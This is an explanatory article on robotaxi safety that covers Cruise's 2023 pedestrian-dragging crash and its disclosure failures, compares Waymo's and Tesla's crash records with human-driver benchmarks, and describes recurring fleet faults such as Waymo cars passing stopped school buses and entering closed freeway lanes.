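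Cruise misled the press. Its staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and they kept saying so hours after senior people knew it was false. They also showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. They had a legitimate complaint about early reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and they were preoccupied with correcting those reports. But Cruise's leaders decided not to correct the company's own account because they didn't want another round of bad news.

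NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and to describe what happened before and after each crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports. NHTSA did receive the full video on 3 October, but the DMV did not receive it until 13 October and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding deserves some scepticism. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Quinn Emanuel also interviewed no regulators and could not be certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV. ABC7 News' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed,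 turned into industry cautionary tale* reports that the video was edited.

Ten months later, Cruise resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company admitted the charge, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise had already sent the agency a video of what the written report left out, so some of this may have been carelessness. But after admitting the charge, Cruise can no longer rely on its lawyers' conclusion that nobody intended to mislead.

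### The bill

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless service in every city, and on 2 November it filed a recall of all 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned on 20 November, according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24 percent of its staff in December.

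*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the software's role to four of them, all of which involved low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The criminal case in November cost it another $500,000 and put it under a three-year agreement that allowed prosecutors to revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms.

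The settlement and federal penalties add up to about $10 million. The Verge Today (2024) reports that Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, or nearly $5 million a day, while its fleet was out of service, so the penalties and settlement equaled about two days of losses. Cruise was slowly returning to the road by then, and CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that it was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas. But GM was paying for a large robotaxi company with no driverless service, and in December it decided to stop funding it.

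### Why GM gave up

John Krafcik, the former Waymo chief executive, thinks Cruise's trouble began when it set its safety targets too low in the race to commercialise, and that raising them later would have cost too much. The Autopian's *How Much Safer Do We Need Cars To Be Than Drivers* reports his theory and the support of at least one former Cruise executive for it.

In Fortune's *The CEO of Cruise explains the challenges of building self-driving cars* (2021), Ammann described the aim as "a positive net impact on road safety", which a fleet could achieve by being 1 percent safer than human drivers. A company with that target can also weigh a terrible crash against millions of uneventful miles, and Vogt made a similar comparison when he refused to ground the fleet. Waymo, by contrast, says that single events have blocked its deployments. After the crash, Cruise's new president, Mo Elshenawy,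 told employees that the company's approach had been "wrong", according to WardsAuto's *Cruise Chief Says Driverless Tech Needs Work to Match Human Capability*.

However, a slogan from an interview isn't an engineering target, and Krafcik's theory flatters the company he used to run. He also doesn't address the possibility that Cruise failed to meet even a low target, which may be the case if the investor's crash figures were roughly right. In that case, Cruise's main problem was expanding without good evidence that its cars were safe enough by its own standard, and a higher target would have helped only if the company had been willing to slow down when it fell short. Scientific American published a similar criticism, that Cruise talked about safety a lot but gave it low priority in important decisions.

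Koopman argues that poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its operations. This explains the suspension well, since the DMV acted after learning what Cruise had not disclosed. But the regulators also said the cars were a danger to the public, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Cruise would have had to fix the pullover fault even if it had disclosed everything on the first morning. Frankness would probably have shortened the suspension and saved some careers, though Uber's nine months off the road after the Tempe crash suggest Cruise would still have faced a long pause.

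Neither theory fully explains why GM stopped funding Cruise 14 months later, when Cruise was already testing again. GM said that expanding a robotaxi business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and that it would concentrate on driver assistance. Ford had made the same choice in 2022 without a comparable crash. The crash and the suspension set Cruise back by more than a year and let Waymo pull ahead, so they probably hastened a decision GM might have made anyway.

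Cruise's internal safety targets would be the best test of Krafcik's explanation. NHTSA's order required the company to report every 90 days on the benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand, and on any results that would require it to scale back. GM withdrew around the time the first report was due.

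## What the crash records of Waymo and Tesla robotaxis show

Waymo kept driving after Cruise stopped, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable streets. Tesla started a robotaxi service in June 2025. By October 2026 it had driven 3.1 million driverless miles and reported that its cars had injured nobody. Waymo's result holds up against most objections. Tesla's is encouraging, but it comes from far less driving and from counting rules that favour the company.

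### Making the comparison fair

Most studies of robotaxi crashes start from the reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025 the order covered any physical contact. NHTSA then raised the minimum damage that triggers a report, bringing it closer to the level at which drivers must call the police.

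The raw crash records need a lot of cleaning before they can be compared with police statistics. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 incidents. There were duplicates because, for example, General Motors and Cruise both had to report each Cruise crash. They dropped another 241 incidents, mostly because they happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no real crash, as when the arm of a parking gate hit a car. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police. Dividing the raw count by miles and comparing the result with police statistics therefore makes robotaxis look several times more dangerous than they are.

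Waymo deals with this by comparing only outcomes that both sides record fairly well, which are injuries, airbag deployments, and serious injuries or deaths. It counts a crash regardless of who caused it or who was hurt.

The human benchmark also has to count vehicles in crashes, as Waymo's does, rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, the police record one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but looks twice as dangerous when compared with the police figure.

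NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries for underreporting.

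Robotaxis drive on a different mix of streets than human drivers do, so a fair comparison has to adjust for where they drive. Suppose human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2. Now suppose a robotaxi fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown and has 3 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers with that mix would average 4.5, so the fleet's rate is a third lower than theirs, even though it is 50 percent higher than the city average. For its comparisons, Waymo uses crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by how much its cars drive there.

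### Waymo's results to June 2026

The crash rates below come from Waymo's page. The counts are worked back from its percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

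Luck can't explain differences this large. If human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes, the chance that a fleet no safer than they are would have only three is far below one in a billion.

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark is largest in San Francisco, at 90 percent, and smallest in Los Angeles, at 65 percent.

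The fleet also grew quickly over this period. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and 170.7 million by the end of 2025. It then added 100 million in six months, or nearly 4 million a week. If the company had expanded faster than its software could handle, the injury rate should have risen.

Waymo's injury crash record apparently didn't worsen in the first half of 2026. An earlier edition of Waymo's page breaks down injury crashes through December 2025 into the same nine types as the current one. Across those types, Waymo had 111 injury crashes by then, 83 percent fewer than the 645 expected. In the following six months it had 56 more, 84 percent fewer than the 344 expected. This comparison assumes Waymo didn't revise its older counts between editions.

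### Why rear-end crashes are the weak spot

Waymo's cars avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. They also had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected for human drivers, 7 that involved pedestrians, against 93, and 9 that involved cyclists, against 65.

Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes against 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. These crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Without them, the overall reduction would be 89 percent.

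The main reason seems to be that other drivers run into Waymo's cars from behind. The IIHS study, which covers 50 million driverless Waymo miles, counted 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Waymo's car was the one struck in 13 of them. Waymo's rate of hitting other vehicles from behind was 91 percent below the human rate. Its rate of being hit was only 40 percent below, a difference that could be due to chance.

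*Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds the same pattern across all robotaxi operators. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often in such crashes.

A car can do little about a distracted driver behind it, but it can make a rear-end crash more likely by braking unexpectedly. The paper looked for signs of this and found that automated vehicles were stationary at impact in 52 percent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven ones. This suggests that automated vehicles aren't being hit because they stop in odd places, but it isn't conclusive, since a car that brakes sharply and is still rolling when hit would count as moving.

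### What outsiders found

Teoh and colleagues used a different method from Waymo's. They read the written account of every incident, and two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over the 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

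Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on just two crashes.

Judging crashes from short written accounts is subjective, and the companies write the accounts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model for similar coding and found that the accounts often leave things out. Among reports that named a police agency in a separate field, the model labelled nearly half as too minor to report, almost always because the account didn't mention the police. The IIHS team may have missed some serious crashes in the same way. But Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64 to match the human rate, and 200 is more than half of all the driverless Waymo incidents in the sample, including scrapes.

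*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study in which the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted insurance claims against the cars rather than crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles there were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which is 88 and 92 percent below the rates for human drivers in the same regions. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. Claims reflect blame more closely than crash counts do, because people normally claim against the party they hold responsible. This is probably why Waymo does even better on claims than on crash counts, since so many of its crashes are other drivers running into it.

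The comparisons agree fairly well, considering how differently the researchers counted.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55 percent |
| | | Injury crashes | 80 percent |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88 percent |
| | | Bodily-injury claims | 92 percent |
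| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68 percent |
| | | Injury crashes | 81 percent |
| Waymo's data page | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82 percent |
| | | Serious injuries or deaths | 95 percent |

### Operators that don't publish their miles

No federal rule makes robotaxi companies report how far they drive, and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough to calculate good crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the types of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share is between a fifth and a little over half of the human share. The mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet is safe, though, because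 a company could have few left-turn crashes and many of every other type.

The paper also describes some ways to misread the federal data. For the operator of a driverless car, Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who searches for "none" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's, and might mistake them for the whole industry's. Counting every tow as a sign of a severe crash would also exaggerate the harm, because companies tow a robotaxi whenever it can't carry on by itself, even if it has only a scratched sensor.

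Cruise's driverless cars had 41 possibly police-reportable crashes in the IIHS counts. Cruise claimed a little over five million miles by October 2023, which gives a rough rate of about 8 crashes per million miles, around six times Waymo's rate and three times the human rate in San Francisco in 2023. The mileage is approximate and Cruise drove mostly on difficult streets, but the result supports the investor's chart that had put Cruise well behind both Waymo and human drivers.

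The study lists 53 Zoox crashes through 2024, ten of them possibly reportable. All of them happened with a person aboard. Without Zoox's mileage, those counts don't show how its safety compares with anyone else's.

### Waymo wrote most of this itself

Waymo reports its own crashes, measures its own miles and builds its own benchmark. A company's own reports can be false, as the criminal case against Cruise, another robotaxi company, showed.

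Waymo's crash reports are public, and it publishes the files researchers need to repeat its calculations. Its methods have been peer reviewed. Hiding an injury crash would be risky, because the other driver, the police and an insurer usually know about it. Waymo's mileage is harder to check, and even the IIHS study relies on the company's own figures. But the difference IIHS found would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles while claiming 50 million.

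Waymo has more discretion over the human benchmark. In Phoenix, the IIHS estimate for human drivers, corrected for unreported crashes, is 1.96 injury crashes per million miles, almost the same as Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. In San Francisco, the corrected IIHS estimate is 1.87, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Much of that gap is probably justified, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. But the San Francisco benchmark accounts for over half of the injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had across all its cities. Replacing it with the IIHS figure is a fairly harsh test, but Waymo would still show large reductions in injury crashes, of 64 percent instead of 90 in San Francisco and 71 percent instead of 82 overall.

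### Drunk drivers, empty cars and easy roads

The human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting, so beating it doesn't prove that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with these people, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive, so nobody can calculate a local crash rate for them. Both points are fair, but they leave the question open. The size of the difference at least partly answers it, because a driver with half the average injury crash rate would still have nearly three times Waymo's rate.

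Koopman's objection about empty cars is stronger. About half of the driverless crashes in both studies involved a car with nobody in it. Among the more serious driverless crashes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, somebody was injured in 44 percent of those with an occupied car and 14 percent of those with an empty one. If every Waymo had carried passengers and the injury rate had risen accordingly, the rate would be about 1.0 per million miles, which is 72 percent below the benchmark instead of 82 percent. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

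David Zipper, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo's weighting accounts for where its cars drive but not when, because the public data on human driving don't include the time of day. This might bias the comparison against Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars drive more at night, when crashes are more common.

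Slower roads probably favour Waymo in comparisons with human drivers. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8 percent of human crashes. Waymo weights the comparison by area, so if its cars keep to a neighbourhood's side streets, they are still compared with drivers on the fast road through it.

The closest match to Zipper's equivalent trip is a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. It covers only that city and an early period, and Waymo says no public data yet allow a broad comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers.

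Waymo has too few driverless freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers, and none of the five areas in its data gets much snow, so the results don't show how its cars would perform in a Boston winter. They also leave out crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash won't count against it, although police databases would also leave out a human driver who did the same. Crash rates miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

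### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its category for serious injuries includes deaths, whoever caused them. Since that category contains three crashes, at most three of the crashes that Waymo has classified could have been fatal. (It leaves out any for which it hasn't yet obtained a police report.)

In the IIHS data, human drivers were in fatal crashes about once every 45 million miles on these cities' surface streets, or about six times in 271.3 million miles. A fleet no better than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time, so even this record can't rule out that Waymo's cars are as deadly as human drivers. If none of the three was fatal, the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer would be much stronger, because such a fleet would have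 no fatal crashes only about 1 time in 400.

Simulations also provide indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had caused in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is promising, but the simulations covered only crashes that people caused, and self-driving cars might cause other kinds of fatal crashes.

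### Tesla's crashes with monitors aboard

Tesla's service in Austin began with a safety monitor in each Model Y. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) counts nine reported crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (Salkunrakentaja, 2026) puts the total by mid-January 2026 at 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles.

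Electrek concluded from the first count that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nine times as often as people, who it said have a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. That comparison makes two of the mistakes described above. The 500,000 figure counts crashes rather than the vehicles involved, and the right number is about 300,000. Electrek also compared all the crashes Tesla had to report, including minor ones, with only the human crashes reported to police. A later estimate, based on Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers, was that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people.

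Even the estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers may be too high. If only 22 percent of Tesla's 14 reported crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as IIHS found for earlier robotaxi reports, Tesla had about three such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles, which is close to the human average. But Tesla filed its reports after NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold, so a larger share may be that serious. If half were, Tesla had one such crash every 114,000 miles, more than twice the human rate.

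Reading the accounts would settle much of this, but Tesla had most of them withheld as confidential. The available details show that the cars hit a bus, a cyclist, an animal at 27 miles per hour and several stationary objects, and that two crashes happened while the car was reversing. The collisions with stationary objects are difficult to blame on other drivers. Tesla later amended one report to say that somebody had needed hospital treatment.

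All of these crashes happened with monitors aboard, so the software alone would presumably have crashed more often, though nobody outside Tesla knows by how much. The crashes gave the public no reason to think the system was ready to drive alone, though they don't prove it was worse than a human driver. Tesla began operating without monitors that same January.

### Tesla's driverless miles

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By Tesla's own benchmark, human drivers would average about one injury crash over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a one-in-three chance of having no injury crashes.

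The mileage then rose steeply, reaching one million by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). By then Tesla had removed the monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. On 3 September Tesla also began public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency immediately opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards.

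Tesla's October 2026 safety report covers 3.1 million miles driven with no employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October. About two-thirds of those miles were in Austin and the rest were in five other cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the results and Tesla's estimates for human drivers. The last column applies the Poisson distribution to those estimates.

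| Outcome | Tesla's count | Expected of human drivers | Chance of none for a fleet no better than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| Pedestrians or cyclists hit | 0 | 0.52 | about 6 in 10 |

If the 9.1 figure is right, the absence of injuries is strong evidence that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do. However, Tesla counts an injury only if its robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. The robotaxi was not at fault, but Waymo would have counted the crash, and it would also be included in an ordinary benchmark of vehicles in injury crashes.

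The benchmark may also be too high for Tesla's driving. Its cars stay off highways and miss some of the late hours when crash rates are higher, because service ended at 10 p.m. in early September and at 2 a.m. for much of the year before that. Using the IIHS figure for human drivers in Austin, 1.42 injury crashes per million miles with no correction for unreported ones, would lower the expected count from 9.1 to 4.4. With that lower count, and with Tesla's one excluded crash put back in, a fleet no better than human drivers would do this well about 1 time in 15. So under the least favourable assumptions the evidence still favours Tesla, but not very strongly.

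Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles to show almost anything about their rate of serious-injury crashes. At Waymo's Austin benchmark for human drivers, 0.17 such crashes per million miles, people driving the same distance would average about 0.5 crashes and would have none about 60 percent of the time.

It also does not show whether Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. At Waymo's injury rate in Austin, 3.1 million miles would produce between one and two injury crashes, and Tesla has had at least one. If Tesla has had only one, its true rate could match Waymo's or be more than three times as high.

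### Slow crashes and missing miles

By October, NHTSA's file held 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, including those with monitors. The cars' median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). Crashes this slow seldom hurt anyone, but they don't show how the cars would perform on faster roads.

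Four of the reports involve Cybercabs in the Austin service. A reversing car hit one and a pickup truck ran into the back of another. A third drove into a deep pothole full of water. The fourth, with a passenger inside, climbed over a concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed the pavement and dropped off the kerb at about 3 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt, but the software drove across a place where people walk and could have hit someone.

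Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and human drivers, which had four more reported crashes in September. Two caused minor injuries, and one happened at 53 miles per hour on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla leaves these cars out of its 3.1 million miles, along with all miles driven with a monitor aboard, which is reasonable because a human was supervising. But they are the only Cybercabs known to have been tested at highway speed, and Tesla withheld its accounts of all four crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the software caused them.

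Some of the crashes Tesla reports happened while a remote operator was helping the car or had taken control of it, so those cars weren't entirely driverless. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter very critical of Tesla, counts five such reports and questions whether the service is really Level 4. That depends on how much of the driving operators do, which five crash reports can't establish. If they occasionally stepped in to free a stuck car, the software was still doing nearly all the driving. If they often drive the cars through difficult spots, Tesla's safety record partly reflects how well people drive remotely. Tesla could clear this up by publishing how many of its miles an operator drove.

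Motorhead also claims that robotaxi crashes have recently increased faster than miles driven. Nobody can check this properly without knowing how many miles the cars drove with monitors, which Tesla doesn't publish either.

More driving will soon resolve some of these questions. Tesla needs about 18 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it beats Waymo's Austin benchmark. Its public counter rose by about half a million miles in the week after the report, and at that pace Tesla would reach 18 million miles by about May 2027. But Tesla plans to move the fleet to version 15 of its software, which Teslarati describes as a new architecture with roughly ten times as many parameters. If it does so before reaching that total, a different system will have driven many of the 18 million miles.

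## Faults that appear or persist as fleets grow

Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do. But in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. None of the known cases caused a collision, so they don't show up in the company's crash rate. A growing fleet can make more mistakes in total even as each car improves. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

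### The same gap in every car

Suppose a software gap makes a robotaxi do something dangerous once every 5 million miles. In a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week, this will happen about once a year, and the engineers may dismiss the first case as a fluke. In a fleet with the same software that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, it will happen about 40 times a year, and people in several cities will see it.

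Robotaxis with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so one confusing row of cones can mislead every car that arrives until somebody moves the cones or reroutes the fleet. Human drivers also make many mistakes, but they make different ones, so if one driver misreads the cones, the next will probably read them correctly.

Developers often try a new release on a few cars first, but this often misses rare faults. If the trial cars drive 100,000 miles a week, they have only about an 8 percent chance of encountering an event that occurs once every 5 million miles in a four-week trial. The developer will most likely see nothing wrong, install the release on every car and discover the fault a week or two later.

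### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a television station aired a video. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week, and it considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

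The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that record drivers who pass illegally. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had not reported any problems with Waymo, but officials checked the recordings after they heard about similar cases in Atlanta. By late November, they had found 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo passed the bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools found six cases.

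Waymo at first said the car in Atlanta had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a more general fault. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped or slowed for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

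Each feature makes sense by itself, but combining them created the danger. Waymo's road tests may have had little chance of revealing it because few school buses run in the summer, though this is speculation. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, when the buses were running again.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that their cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

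A crash rate would not have revealed this fault. Austin and Atlanta together counted 26 illegal passes between August and early December, while Waymo's fleet drove about 30 million miles. At the company's usual rate, it would have had about 20 injury crashes in that time. Even if one in a hundred illegal passes injured a child, the 26 passes would have added only about a quarter of a crash to the expected total, or roughly 1 percent.

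### Why the update did not settle the matter

Austin's school district recorded a 20th case of a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a school bus after the company said it had fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The district had recorded 24 cases by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB then opened its own investigation.

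A case on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

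The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the agent answered incorrectly. Whatever the reason, the design seems questionable because it let one mistaken answer override a correct stop. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus delays a passenger by perhaps a minute, while moving too soon could kill a child. Waymo could make the car wait until its own cameras detect that the stop arm has folded away, or have it ask a second agent before it moves.

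Waymo's cars probably passed buses for several reasons from the beginning. In its recall filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had corrected, but Austin alone had found 19 cases by late November. An update could have completely removed that fault and still left other causes in place.

The January incident also gives Waymo some support, because five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, but one incident is very little evidence.

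On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo finished installing it. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

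"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. For example, NHTSA might have counted 12 incidents before 17 November 2025, when the faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks, and 13 after. If all 13 happened in the next nine weeks, the update would have made little difference. If they were spread over the year to November 2026, when Waymo's cars covered about ten times as many miles as in the first nine weeks, the rate per mile would have fallen by roughly 90 percent.

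Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which would be consistent with a large improvement. However, a violation leads to a citation only when a camera or police officer catches it, and Austin's violations went unnoticed for weeks even with cameras on the buses. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had failed to fully address the problem. That was clearly true in January, but NHTSA hasn't released the figures needed to tell whether it was still true in November.

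### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

The freeway incidents show even more clearly how a shared fault produces clusters. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more cars did the same, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working.

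Waymo recorded 13 incidents in just over five weeks, 12 of them on two days. Independent mistakes would rarely cluster like that. Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that didn't recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights in May, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

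Waymo took its cars off freeways again, updated all of them by 29 June and recalled 3,871 vehicles. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in other states.

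Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One was its second recall for closed freeway lanes, and the company had not finished developing the remedy. The other concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of him.

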